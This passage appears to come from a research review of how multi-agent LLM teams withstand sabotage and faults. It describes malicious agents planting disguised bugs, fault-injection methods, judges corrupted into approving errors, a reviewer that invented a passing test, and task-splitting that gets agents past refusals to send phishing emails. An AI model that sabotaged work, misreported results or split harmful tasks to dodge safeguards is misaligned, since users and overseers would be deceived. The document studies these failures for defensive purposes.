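Swapping the order of two auditors raised accuracy from 37% to 61% in one comparison. Auditors from the model's own family did more damage than a mixed group, so building a whole review panel from one provider's models may be risky. The reviewers are likely to share mistakes, and the actor may be more likely to accept their critiques.

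The effect is much larger than in the group discussions described earlier, where only about 3% of honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Those agents had documents to check. They were also reading peers' opinions, which a model may give less weight than a claim that auditors have already agreed. Nobody has varied these conditions within one experiment, so the cause of the difference is uncertain.

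### A saboteur, a reviewer and a fixer

*Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (McAllister, Abdidizaji and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on reviewing a malicious agent's work. It tested a chain in which three agents planned a short Python program and a fourth, the engineer, wrote it. The malicious engineer was told to add subtle bugs, such as stopping a loop one step early, and to write comments that made the code look correct.

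In one version, the engineer's code was the final output. In the other, a reviewer checked the code and, if it found a problem, a separate fixer rewrote the code instead of the malicious engineer. All the agents in a run used the same model. The table gives the percentage of the 164 problems that were solved.

| Model | Honest engineer, no review | Malicious engineer, no review | Malicious engineer, reviewer and fixer |
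|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion parameters | 84.1 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 91.5 | 70.7 | 92.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 97.6 | 43.9 | 97.0 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 62.8 | 54.9 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 84.1 | 56.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 84.1 | 60.4 | 81.1 |

Without review, larger models generally did more damage because they were better at following the instruction to plant a bug. The smallest models in the study, with fewer than a billion parameters, did no measurable harm because they solved few problems even without sabotage. But the larger models were also better at finding and repairing bugs. With the largest Qwen model, sabotage reduced performance by 53.7 percentage points without review and 0.6 with it.

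The reviewer caught many of the planted bugs even though it ran the same model as the saboteur. This is probably because the model knew how to solve the problem and got it wrong on instruction, so an honest copy could recognise the error. Genuine mistakes may come from blind spots that the reviewer shares. When the engineer was honest, adding the reviewer and the fixer changed the score by no more than two problems out of 164 in 18 of 20 comparisons. With the largest Qwen model, the same pair undid nearly all the sabotage but corrected almost none of the team's honest errors.

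This agrees with what Huang, Chen and colleagues found about self-correction. The two exceptions came with longer prompts taken from MetaGPT, the simulated software company. The smallest Qwen model solved four fewer problems with the reviewer and fixer than without them. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model often wrote plans instead of code, and adding the pair raised its score from 30% to 49%.

The researchers examined 19 cases in which sabotage by the larger models survived review. The reviewer missed the bug in seven of them. It didn't run the code, and in one case it invented a successful test. Running that test would have returned the wrong position for a number in a list, but the reviewer's report gave the correct position as the program's actual output.

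In 11 other cases, the reviewer raised a problem but the fixer's version still failed. One program had to recognise products of three prime numbers, but it counted each prime only once and so rejected 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2. The reviewer described the fault exactly, but the fixer added an unrelated shortcut and left the fault in place. A good critic therefore isn't enough if r is low.

In the last case, the gate failed. The reviewer correctly rejected the code, and its report advised checking the corrected version until it earned the status "NO_ISSUES". The program that read the report searched for that phrase, found it and treated the rejection as an approval. A clear verdict in a separate field would have avoided this.

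McAllister and colleagues suggest that chains have looked fragile partly because earlier experiments gave them no way to correct errors. Huang and colleagues, a different team from the one that studied self-correction, ran those experiments. They also tried letting agents challenge each other and adding an inspector, and recovered up to 96.4% of errors.

The experiment tested only short problems, and each agent could see the full task. The saboteur did not adapt to the reviewer or try to mislead the fixer, and no other agent was malicious. A malicious planner could give the engineer, the reviewer and the fixer the same false specification. The largest models had 27 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show whether repair keeps pace with sabotage in today's leading models.

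### When a loop protects and when it fails

*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of faults, including bad plans, lost information and contradictory instructions. It compared existing systems, including MetaGPT, which passes work along a chain, and Table-Critic, which answers questions about tables. In Table-Critic, one agent drafts an answer and a judge checks it. If the judge finds an error, other agents criticise and refine the answer, and the cycle can repeat.

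According to the paper's abstract, closed loops neutralised over 40% of the faults that made linear workflows collapse. That figure appears to come from the tests of planning faults. After researchers corrupted their plans, Table-Critic still solved more than 89% of the tasks it had solved before, while MetaGPT solved as few as 44%. The gap of about 45 percentage points is the difference between two systems' scores and does not show how many faults a loop repaired.

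The comparison was also not controlled, since MetaGPT wrote programs and Table-Critic answered questions about tables. The difference in tasks may account for some of the gap. McAllister and colleagues provide stronger evidence for adding a critic because they kept the task and the model the same. Their chain included only one pass of review, which suggests that a system can gain much of the benefit without repeated rounds.

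Table-Critic's loop was much less useful when the user's request was contradictory or vague. The system then solved between 17% and 41% of the tasks it had solved before. MetaGPT did worse, at no more than 14%. A critic can compare an answer with the question, but if the question is missing a necessary detail, checking the answer again will not supply it, and the agents would have to ask the user.

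Faulty tool calls were easier to repair. When an agent used the wrong format, the tool returned an error, and the agent could try again. MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes under this fault despite having no critic. The error message served as outside feedback, as the test results did in Reflexion.

Jia and colleagues also attacked the judge. They changed its instructions so that it would trust the drafting agent unconditionally, then put errors into the drafts. Table-Critic still solved 70.6% of the tasks it had solved before when it ran on DeepSeek-V3, but only 6.3% when it ran on GPT-5, the stronger model. GPT-5 followed the corrupted instruction and approved the errors, while DeepSeek-V3 often checked the drafts despite it. In MetaGPT, a similar instruction to trust other agents' output reduced this share to zero with both models.

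## Faults injected into chains, peer groups and hierarchies

Huang and colleagues compared chains, peer groups and hierarchies using six existing multi-agent systems. They made one agent in each system faulty and measured how far the score fell.

Two of the systems are chains. MetaGPT, the simulated software company, has five agents, and Self-collaboration has an analyst, a coder and a tester. Two are peer groups, whose agents exchange messages in both directions with no leader. In Camel, a "user" agent repeatedly asks an "assistant" to improve its work, and in SPP one model plays two to five characters who talk to each other. The last two are hierarchies, which mix one-way and two-way links. MAD has two debaters and a judge, and AgentVerse has four agents, including a planner, a solver and a critic.

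In the main tests, the faulty agent was always one that did the work, such as the coder, the assistant, a debater or the solver. The tasks were 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate and 80 judgements about which of two chatbot answers was better. Scores ran from 0 to 100. The systems used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old, so the results are an early baseline.

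### Rewriting an agent or altering its messages

Huang and colleagues created faults in two ways. AutoTransform uses a language model to rewrite an agent's instructions. The model works out the agent's task from the original instructions, lists errors that other agents would be unlikely to notice, and writes new instructions that keep the same job but add those errors. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and alters the messages it sends. In a team that processes invoices, AutoTransform would instruct the agent that reads the invoice to misread prices. AutoInject would change a correctly read $310 to $370 on the way to the next agent.

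AutoInject's two settings are P_m, the share of the agent's messages that it alters, and P_e, the share of lines or sentences that it changes in each of those messages. In the main tests, P_m was 1 and P_e was 0.2. AutoTransform has no such settings to control the error rate. When the researchers asked for syntax errors in 20% of an agent's lines, GPT-3.5 put them in 1.6% on average. When they asked for 40%, the average was 9.5%, and individual results ranged from 0% to 90%.

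An agent rewritten to make errors can also go back to working correctly. Agents running GPT-3.5 gradually lost track of their instructions to make errors and complied when other agents asked for corrections. GPT-4o followed the instructions more closely. AutoTransform cut GPT-4o's average score across the three arrangements from 67.5 to 49.3, while AutoInject cut it to 56.2. With GPT-3.5, both methods cut the average score from 54.3 to between 42 and 43.

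### How far each arrangement fell

The table gives the performance drop in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model and method | Chains | Peer groups | Hierarchies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AutoTransform | 17.4 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-3.5, AutoInject | 17.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o, AutoTransform | 37.1 | 10.6 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o, AutoInject | 23.0 | 7.0 | 3.8 |
| Average | 23.7 | 10.5 | 5.5 |

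Hierarchies ranked first and chains last in every row. Huang and colleagues credit the higher-level agent, which can choose between several versions of an answer from agents working on the same sub-task. Peer groups and chains have no such agent, and in chains a later agent also can't send work back.

The paper also reports drops for hierarchies of 12.1% and 9.2% in its conclusion and 5.5% in the abstract of the published version. The two larger figures match the results for GPT-3.5 alone, as percentages of its fault-free score of 53.0. AutoTransform lowered that score by 6.43 points, or 12.1%, and AutoInject lowered it by 4.88 points, or 9.2%. The 5.5 is the average drop in points across both models and both methods, although the abstract prints it with a percent sign. An earlier version of the abstract gave 9.2% for hierarchies, 26.0% for peer groups and 31.2% for chains, which are the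 relative drops for GPT-3.5 with AutoInject.

The averages come from few systems. Self-collaboration and SPP took part only in the programming task, so MetaGPT was the only chain and Camel the only peer group on the other three tasks. Any weakness in MetaGPT's prompts would look like a weakness of chains. The six systems also differ in their roles, instructions and number of agents, all of which could affect the results.

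In a smaller test that held more of these things constant, Huang and colleagues connected four GPT-3.5 agents either as a star, with a leader and three workers, or as a full mesh. On the 50 arithmetic questions, the star got 18 right with no faults injected, 15 with AutoTransform and 14 with AutoInject. The mesh got 14, 10 and 8. The star scored higher in all three conditions, but it lost only one or two fewer correct answers to the faults than the mesh did.

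The ranking was less stable with Llama 3.1 70B. Under AutoTransform, the hierarchy lost 9.2 points, the peer group 37.8 and the chain 61.9. Under AutoInject, the hierarchy again lost the least, 20.5 points, but the peer group lost 40.2 points and the chain only 35.1. The advantage of hierarchies over the other two arrangements is therefore better supported than the advantage of peer groups over chains.

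### When the fault is higher up

All the hierarchy results in the table depend on an honest judge or critic. Huang and colleagues also injected some faults higher in the hierarchy, and scores were lower. Camel's programming score was 25.3 when they corrupted its user agent, compared with 29.3 when they corrupted its assistant. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a corrupted product manager, compared with 26.8 with a corrupted coder. An agent may follow a bad instruction from above without checking it, because its role is to carry out instructions.

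Other tests gave AgentVerse two faulty agents. On the 50 arithmetic questions, the team got 14 right without a fault and 10 when AutoInject altered the solver's messages. The score fell to 7 when the critic was also faulty, and to 6 when the second faulty agent was the planner instead. With AutoTransform, the team got 8 right with a faulty solver, 7 with a faulty solver and critic, and 1 with a faulty solver and planner.

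With GPT-4o, an honest agent working alone averaged 60.5 and an honest team averaged 65.8, but a team with an AutoTransform agent averaged 50.3. A company unsure about one member of its team might therefore do better with a single agent it trusts. If that single agent is faulty, however, the result is worse. A lone GPT-3.5 agent fell from 48.0 to 21.7 under AutoTransform, well below the 38.2 that chains scored with a faulty agent.

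### Why programs suffered most

Programming scores fell by 22.6 points on average, arithmetic by 9.9, judgements of chatbot answers by 5.4 and translation by 4.7. One wrong character can make a program fail all its tests, whereas a slightly wrong translation can still score well because it is scored on how close it is to a reference translation. The small drop in translation therefore doesn't mean the agents caught the errors. Huang and colleagues noticed that errors were often overlooked in the more subjective tasks, where the agents had no strict standard to check against.

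The researchers also compared two types of error in programming tasks. A semantic error leaves code that looks normal but does the wrong thing, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. A syntactic error breaks the grammar of the programming language. The table shows the percentage of problems each system solved with GPT-3.5 and AutoInject.

| System | No fault | Semantic errors | Syntactic errors |
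|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-collaboration (chain) | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel (peer group) | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP (peer group) | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| MAD (hierarchy) | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
| AgentVerse (hierarchy) | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

Semantic errors did more harm than syntactic ones, with average scores of 39.2 and 47.8 respectively. Language models are trained on a great deal of working code, so syntactic errors are easy for them to detect. Code with a semantic error resembles working code, and an agent has to understand what the program is for to find the error. Self-collaboration was barely affected by syntactic errors because it runs its programs through an external compiler, which rejects code it cannot parse. SPP and AgentVerse did worse with syntactic errors than with semantic ones.

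The semantic column also weakens the case for ranking the arrangements. Peer groups lost about 32 points on average, and chains lost 29. AgentVerse started from a higher score than MetaGPT but lost the same 23.2 points. Most of the hierarchies' advantage here came from MAD, where the second debater was honest and had attempted the whole problem.

The number of bad messages mattered more than the number of errors in each one. With 20% of messages altered and 20% of the lines changed in each, the six systems averaged 60.6. Raising the share of altered messages to 60% lowered the average to 47.5, while raising the share of changed lines to 60% lowered it only to 53.8. In three systems, changing 60% of the lines did slightly less harm than changing 40%, probably because other agents noticed the damage and asked for a new version.

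### Errors that improved the result

MAD solved 67.1% of problems when syntactic errors were injected and 62.2% without any fault. To explain such improvements, Huang and colleagues suggest that an obvious error can make another agent demand a correction, and that the revision may then fix older mistakes too. In one case, Camel's program for Fibonacci numbers already gave the wrong value for the first number. AutoInject introduced errors into the lines that followed. The other agent pointed out only the new errors, but the assistant fixed the old one as well.

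The second reason applies to debates, where agents running the same model can get stuck repeating themselves and a strange answer may push them to consider something new. This would explain why almost all the improvements came from AutoInject. An AutoTransform agent tries to hide its errors, so it rarely gives the others a reason to reconsider.

Camel's agents spent more rounds on the harder problems and still failed them, so longer conversations were not a sign of successful repair. Before the faults were injected, Camel averaged about 9.3 rounds on problems it solved and 9.8 on those it failed. With injected errors, the averages were 8.9 and 11.6.

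### The Challenger and the Inspector

Huang and colleagues then tried two defences that resemble critique. The Challenger is an added instruction for every agent to question the work it receives. The Inspector is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds. The table gives the programming scores for Self-collaboration, the chain of analyst, coder and tester.

| Defence | No fault | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
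|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

AutoTransform lowered the undefended chain's score from 76.2 to 43.3, a loss of 32.9 points. Using both defences raised the score to 75.0, recovering 31.7 points, or 96.4% of the loss. This figure is the best case and measures lost points, although the published abstract describes it as recovering up to 96.4% of errors. Under AutoInject, the same two defences recovered 32.9 of 35.3 lost points, or 93%.

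The Challenger achieved its result without adding an agent. The tester could already find many of the errors, and new instructions allowed it to object. This supports the earlier point that agents may ignore a mistake they detect because objecting is not part of their role. With honest agents, neither defence changed the score by more than about three problems out of 164. This agrees with the self-correction research, in which models gained little from reviewing their own honest mistakes.

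The tests covered only programming, and neither defence was itself faulty. A faulty Inspector could alter every message in the system, which would give it more power than any faulty agent in the main tests.

### When the message is at fault

A team can also fail when all its agents are honest. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents, or replaced them with outdated ones. They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash and two versions of Qwen on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration, programming and office work, and analysed 15,882 runs in which the fault took effect.

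The study compared three designs. In the "sequential" design, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes the result to a deciding agent. The "flat" design adds a link to the sequential chain that carries a copy of the worker's evidence straight to the deciding agent. In the "hierarchical" design, a supervisor gives the task to a worker, checks the evidence the worker returns, and decides.

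With faults injected, the flat design completed 53.0% of its runs successfully, compared with 3.3% for the sequential design and 3.2% for the hierarchical one. The choice of model mattered much less. In a matched set of runs, switching models turned 0.2% to 4.5% of failures into successes, while switching to the flat design did so for 19.3% to 27.0%.

The flat design's lead depended heavily on where the faults occurred. In the main test, five of the six types of fault affected the worker's evidence on its way to the next agent, where the flat design has a second route. The flat design succeeded about 66 percentage points more often than the others when that message was lost, and about 42 points more often when it was altered. But when the fault affected the request to the worker or the result of a tool, before the routes separated, the designs' success rates were within 0.7 points of each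 other. A test with more of these early faults would have produced a much smaller overall gap.

Workers can also recover lost information without a second route. In website administration, the worker called its tools repeatedly and sometimes got the lost data again. Zhou and colleagues followed 110 DeepSeek runs, in the sequential and hierarchical designs, in which a tool's result went missing. In 82 of them the worker later received another table of data, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the worker had finished and its evidence was lost as it was passed on, no agent called the tools again, and every run failed.

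### Failures that nobody noticed

The extra route helped mainly with failures that were already visible. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent when the work continues with no immediate sign of trouble but the task later fails. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. It was zero when the worker's evidence never arrived, because a missing message usually stops the work.

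In one forum task, the worker's message to the verifier lost three pieces of evidence but remained readable, and the verifier accepted it. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required that evidence.

In matched runs with complete records, the sequential design failed 94.6% of the time and the flat design 32.1%. The rates of silent failure were similar, at 17.6% of all runs in the sequential design and 16.6% in the flat one. Silent failures therefore made up 18.6% of failures in the sequential design and 51.6% in the flat one. Incomplete or altered messages caused nearly all of the silent failures.

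Zhou and colleagues also tested two kinds of protection. The first resends lost requests and removes duplicates. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and consistent, and obtains it again if it isn't. Of 106 failures, the first rescued 67.9% and the second the remaining 32.1%, with no overlap. Forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence did not help because the copy contained the same error, so the worker's side had to make a fresh observation.

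In a smaller test with only the original evidence corrupted, the two protections together raised the sequential design from 0 successes in 18 runs to 18. When the replacement evidence was corrupted too, the sequential design fell back to 0. The flat design still succeeded in all 18 runs, but it also fell to 0 once corruption reached both routes.

The final result could also be correct despite an error along the way. In one set of tests, the unprotected flat design completed every task, although an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of the runs. The checks eliminated these errors without changing the final score. Without the checks, a later task that reused the incorrect evidence could have gone wrong.

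### Why hierarchy did well in one study and badly in the other

The two studies use "flat" and "hierarchical" for different arrangements. Huang and colleagues' flat systems are groups of peers that talk in both directions, while Zhou and colleagues' flat system is a chain with one extra link. In MAD, the hierarchical system that best resisted semantic errors, a judge compares the work of two debaters. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical system has one supervisor and one worker, so if the worker's evidence is lost, the supervisor has nothing to compare.

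The two faults also need different remedies. Suppose the worker in an invoice team misreads a price of $2,400 and reports $2,640. An extra link would only deliver the wrong figure twice, but a second worker who reads the invoice independently would report $2,400 and give the supervisor a reason to check. Now suppose the worker reports $2,400 but the message never arrives. An extra link solves this problem with one more message, whereas a second worker would have to repeat the whole job.

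Hierarchies did well when the higher-level agent had another version of the work and badly when its only source failed. This comparison is an inference from the two designs, because neither study tested both worker mistakes and lost messages on the same systems. A hierarchy with several workers and two message routes from each might withstand both kinds of fault, but a faulty supervisor could still ignore everything it received.

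### Saboteurs among agents doing the same job

Experiments in which every member attempts the whole task fit this explanation. Osimi and Khoriaty aimed their research at software teams, but their main sabotage results come from school science questions with four possible answers. GPT-4o mini agents spoke in a random order for two rounds, and saboteurs argued for wrong answers. Accuracy fell by at most 6 percentage points as long as honest agents outnumbered saboteurs. After the first saboteur, adding more along with more honest agents made little difference.

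The model got 90% of the questions right alone, so its honest copies had a strong starting point. The saboteurs also coordinated poorly. Accuracy was 20.3% with three saboteurs that had no way to work together, compared with under 8% when a team of saboteurs cooperated smoothly. Random guessing would give about 25%. Earlier sections described attackers that coordinated better and did much more damage, so this result applies mainly to simple sabotage.

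*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams on two exercises in ranking supplies by their usefulness for survival, one set on the Moon and one at sea. One member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the group, but the teams' results barely suffered. The paper suggests that agents compromise between everyone's views, which dilutes an extreme ranking. Compromise also dilutes good advice, and the paper's main finding is that teams fail to make full use of their best member.

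### Which parts of the three patterns these experiments test

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested a blackboard, crowdsourcing or reflexion by name, but several of their systems contain parts of these patterns. Like crowdsourcing, MAD collects several answers to the same question and has an aggregator, the judge. However, its debaters read each other's arguments, so their answers are not independent. Zhou and colleagues' flat design duplicates a message but not the work behind it, so it tests redundant delivery and does not show how well a majority vote would handle a worker's mistake.

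The Challenger, the Inspector and AgentVerse's critic resemble reflexion most closely. The evidence checks in Zhou and colleagues' study also detect a fault and seek a correction, but they return to the source for new information instead of asking an agent to reconsider what it already has, so they are closer to the outside feedback that worked well in the original Reflexion method.

The blackboard is the least tested of the three patterns. MetaGPT keeps a shared store of messages, as a blackboard does, yet it was one of the most fragile systems in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They classified it as a chain because its agents work in a fixed order. Its programming score fell from 50.0 to 26.8 when the coder's messages contained semantic errors, even though its agents had access to earlier work.

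Jia and colleagues found that such a store handles missing information well. When they removed important details from agents' output, MetaGPT still solved more than 90% of the tasks it had solved before, because later agents could find those details in the store. Camel, whose two agents pass information back and forth without a store, still solved about 67% of its earlier tasks. MetaGPT was writing programs while Camel was using a simulated online shop, so the store may not account for the whole gap.

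False information was a much harder problem for MetaGPT. When Jia and colleagues replaced correct facts with plausible false ones, MetaGPT kept 45% of its successes with GPT-5 and 23% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 did better by comparing what it received with the original task. An agent that notices missing information has a reason to search the store, but nothing appears to be missing when a plausible false fact has replaced the correct one.

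## Single agents, hubs, chains and shared memory given harmful requests

In the experiments so far, the trouble mostly started inside the team or in the messages between its members. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues studied an outside threat, in which a malicious user asks honest agents for something harmful, such as a phishing email or malware. The study shows whether an arrangement helps agents recognise and refuse such requests. This tests the three patterns as safeguards only indirectly, because a team that is good at refusing harmful requests might still accept a false invoice total from one of its own members.

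### Thirteen arrangements and four outcomes

Hagag and colleagues took harmful requests from three existing tests for single agents: 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 tasks on a desktop computer. They gave these requests to 13 arrangements of agents. One was a single agent with all the tools. Six were stars, in which a central orchestrator directed either one all-purpose executor or two to four specialists. The others were a chain, a mesh, and four versions of the star and mesh in which agents could see more of the work. In the browser, one of the four specialists clicked, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one opened pages.

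Each attempt ended in one of four ways: the agents refused in planning, before any work began; refused in execution, after one agent had handed part of the job to another; partly carried out the task, taking at least one harmful action without finishing; or completed it. In the browser, a single agent running GPT-4o refused 75% of requests in planning and 1% in execution, partly carried out 14% and completed 10%. The star with four specialists refused 45% in planning and 2% in execution, partly carried out 22% and completed 31%.

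### The riskiest arrangement changed with the job

The table gives the percentage of harmful and ordinary tasks that GPT-4o completed. Each team in it has four specialists.

| Arrangement | Browser, harmful | Browser, ordinary | Code, harmful | Code, ordinary | Desktop, harmful | Desktop, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10.0 | 92.9 | 9.4 | 58.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Star | 31.0 | 97.6 | 17.5 | 48.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
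| Chain | 16.0 | 95.2 | 42.5 | 56.0 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 81.0 | 20.6 | 54.0 | 13.6 | 0.0 |

The star completed the most harmful tasks in the browser but the fewest of the three teams on code and on the desktop. The chain did worst on code, where its agents followed the usual engineering order. Once again, ordinary performance gave no warning. In the browser, the star was slightly better than the single agent at ordinary tasks and completed three times as many harmful ones. (The range of 54% to 56% quoted earlier for ordinary coding tasks comes from the paper's text, but its results table has 48% for the star.)

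Hub systems with a single executor completed only 3% to 5% of the harmful browser tasks, because the orchestrator usually refused during planning. The rate rose to 38% when two specialists replaced the executor, and was 27% with three. On code tasks, however, even a single executor raised the rate from 9.4% to between 14.4% and 25.0%.

The desktop percentages represent 2, 4, 7 and 6 of the 44 tasks, too few to rank the teams. They also depend on whether partly completed tasks count as harm. Including those tasks brings the single agent to 10, the star to 7, the chain to 10 and the mesh to 9, so no team was worse than the single agent. In the browser and on code, the star and the chain are well above the single agent on either count.

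The single GPT-4o agent's score can change with the software around the model, its instructions and the standard for success. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites an earlier experiment on the same browser test in which attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 74% of the time when the user simply made the harmful request.

### How splitting a task can hide its purpose

Hagag and colleagues suggest that splitting a task hides its purpose from the agents that carry it out. In one browser task, the user requested an email that impersonated a vendor and mentioned an upcoming meeting in order to obtain sensitive project details. A single GPT-4o agent received the whole request and refused. In the star arrangement, the orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, the subject and a polite message, then told another to click "Send". Each specialist started every step afresh and saw only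 its current instruction. Neither refused, and the team sent the email in the test environment.

This account does not explain everything. The orchestrator had read the user's request, yet refusals in planning fell from 75% to 45%. The researchers describe a gap in responsibility, in which the orchestrator divides up the work without judging it and the specialists cannot judge what they don't see. Small steps alone did not cause the jump, since one of the single-executor stars also handed over one action at a time and completed only 3% of the harmful browser tasks. Agents in the mesh could see the goal, which might explain why the mesh was safer than the star in the browser, but it completed slightly more harmful tasks than the star on code and on the desktop. In a later summary of the paper, the researchers write that they cannot yet isolate the mechanism from other differences between the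 tests.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its 300 desktop tasks, the user's instruction was harmless and the danger lay in what the agent found or did along the way, such as opening a scam email and running the malicious script attached to it. A task counted as harmful if any of three attempts caused harm. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone and on 92.7% when a GPT-5 orchestrator directed it.

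The researchers then chose 43 tasks that Claude had consistently refused alone but not in the team, and had it work on them alone again. Claude caused harm on 27.9% of the tasks when it received the user's instruction, and on 79.1% when it received the orchestrator's list of sub-tasks. The model and the tasks were the same, so the difference came from the instructions. The difference would probably be smaller on randomly selected tasks, because the researchers picked ones on which the team had failed.

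They also asked Claude to infer the user's aim from the sub-tasks and used its answer as the instruction. The rate was then 86.1%, so seeing all the sub-tasks did not work as well as seeing the original request.

The orchestrator refused somewhat more often when sub-tasks were larger. In a test on 80 tasks, it refused 5 when each sub-task allowed at most two steps, and 15 when it had to put the whole job into one instruction. Writing out the full plan seems to have made the danger easier to notice.

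### Letting every agent read the whole history

Shared memory is these teams' closest feature to a blackboard. In the basic star and mesh, each agent's record was private. Hagag and colleagues also tested a second version, in which agents could reread their own earlier reasoning, and a third, in which every agent could read the whole team's actions, observations and reasoning. The shared record differs from the blackboards described earlier because agents did not choose what to post and no critic or cleaner maintained it. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o teams completed.

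| Team | Private memory | Own reasoning | Full shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31.0 | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| Browser, mesh | 7.0 | 11.0 | 8.0 |
| Code, star | 17.5 | 21.2 | 23.8 |
| Code, mesh | 20.6 | 19.4 | 15.0 |
| Desktop, star | 9.1 | 13.6 | 9.1 |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6 | 15.9 | 18.2 |

On code, full sharing was associated with more harm in the star and less in the mesh. Refusals during execution fell from 31.9% to 25.0% in the star and rose from 26.9% to 31.9% in the mesh. The researchers suggest that agents in the mesh could check shared code for harmful patterns, whereas elsewhere sharing may help agents coordinate on a harmful task. The star's results fit poorly with the idea that harm occurs because the task's purpose is hidden. Specialists that could read the orchestrator's reasoning should have understood that purpose better, but they did not refuse more often.

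Most of these differences are too small to need an explanation. The rise from 13.6% to 18.2% in the desktop mesh is the difference between six and eight tasks out of 44. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval is 6% to 27% for six tasks and 10% to 32% for eight.

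Both versions of the mesh faced the same tasks, so a better test would look at which results changed. At least two must have changed. If exactly two did, both got worse, which would happen a quarter of the time if each change were equally likely to go either way. Scoring errors could also produce a gap of this size. After the main round of corrections, the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining records and found discrepancies in 7%. They corrected those too, but the same rate among the unchecked records would affect about three tasks in 44.

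The changes on code are less fragile, at 28 tasks out of 160 against 38 in the star and 33 against 24 in the mesh. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, chance alone would still produce a gap at least that large in about one of every five or six comparisons. Chance is much less likely to explain the largest differences between arrangements, such as 10 harmful browser tasks out of 100 for the single agent against 31 for the star.

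The researchers' own counts vary with how large a difference they treat as a change. The paper lists one of the six combinations as safer with more sharing, two as worse and three as unaffected. The later summary, which compares private with full shared memory, lists one as safer, one as unchanged and four as slightly worse.

### Stronger and weaker models

The model usually mattered more than the type of memory. In the browser star, full sharing changed the share of harmful tasks completed from 3% to 1% with GPT-5.4, from 37% to 41% with Qwen3-VL and from 35% to 45% with Llama 70B. In the mesh, Qwen3-VL's rate rose again, from 20% to 29%, but Llama's fell from 36% to 34%. GPT-5.4 completed no more than 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement. On code, its worst result was two tasks completed out of 160, in the chain.

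GPT-5.4 did less well on the desktop. It completed 11.4% of the harmful tasks alone and 15.9% in two of the single-executor stars, while GPT-4o alone completed 4.5%. Yet GPT-5.4 alone refused more requests than GPT-4o alone. It probably completed more harmful tasks because it is better at operating a desktop. Working alone, GPT-5.4 completed 42% of the ordinary desktop tasks and GPT-4o only 2%, so GPT-4o would be unlikely to finish many harmful tasks even when it didn't refuse them.

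Sharing also had uneven effects on ordinary work. It raised GPT-4o's success in the browser mesh from 81.0% to 97.6%, removing the main drawback of the safest team there. On the desktop, it cut GPT-5.4's success from 22% to 6% in the star and from 28% to 4% in the mesh, possibly because a long shared history took up context that the agents needed.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, also found large differences between models. They gave six models 49 harmful tasks, first with each model working alone and then with one copy able to delegate to another. The rate of full execution was higher in pairs for four models and lower for two. It rose from 30.6% to 77.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and fell from 20.4% to 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's delegating copy refused 71% of the requests, compared with 59% when Claude worked alone, and the second copy could also refuse.

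Some of the increases are probably overstated. The delegating agent's instructions pressed it to finish, for example by setting a deadline, while the single agent's did not. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's rate for the pair was 46.9%, so delegation alone accounts for only about a third of the rise. The measure also counts a task as fully executed whenever the second agent does everything the first one asked, even if the first had removed the harmful part. GPT-5's delegating copy passed on clearly harmful instructions in 2% of tasks, but its second copy fully executed 36.7%. Ying and colleagues conclude that the first copy often failed to remove enough of the harmful content, though some of the work may have been harmless.

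Warning the delegating agent that it would be responsible for the second agent's actions lowered DeepSeek's rate from 77.6% to about 22% but raised GPT-5's from 36.7% to 53.1%. A company that tests this safeguard on one model therefore can't assume it will work on another.

### No hostile agents and no monitors

Hagag and colleagues did not put hostile agents inside their teams or hide instructions in web pages. They also did not poison the shared memory, so their results cannot show how agents would treat a false entry. They did not test dedicated monitors or stages that check work against a policy.

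The chain's poor result on code is weak evidence against adding a critic, because none of the agents had safety instructions. The chain's third agent was a reviewer, but its job was to check whether the program was correct. In an example from the star, an agent with the same role reviewed a program for flooding another computer with traffic and confirmed that it met the specification. A reviewer told to consider the program's purpose might have stopped it.

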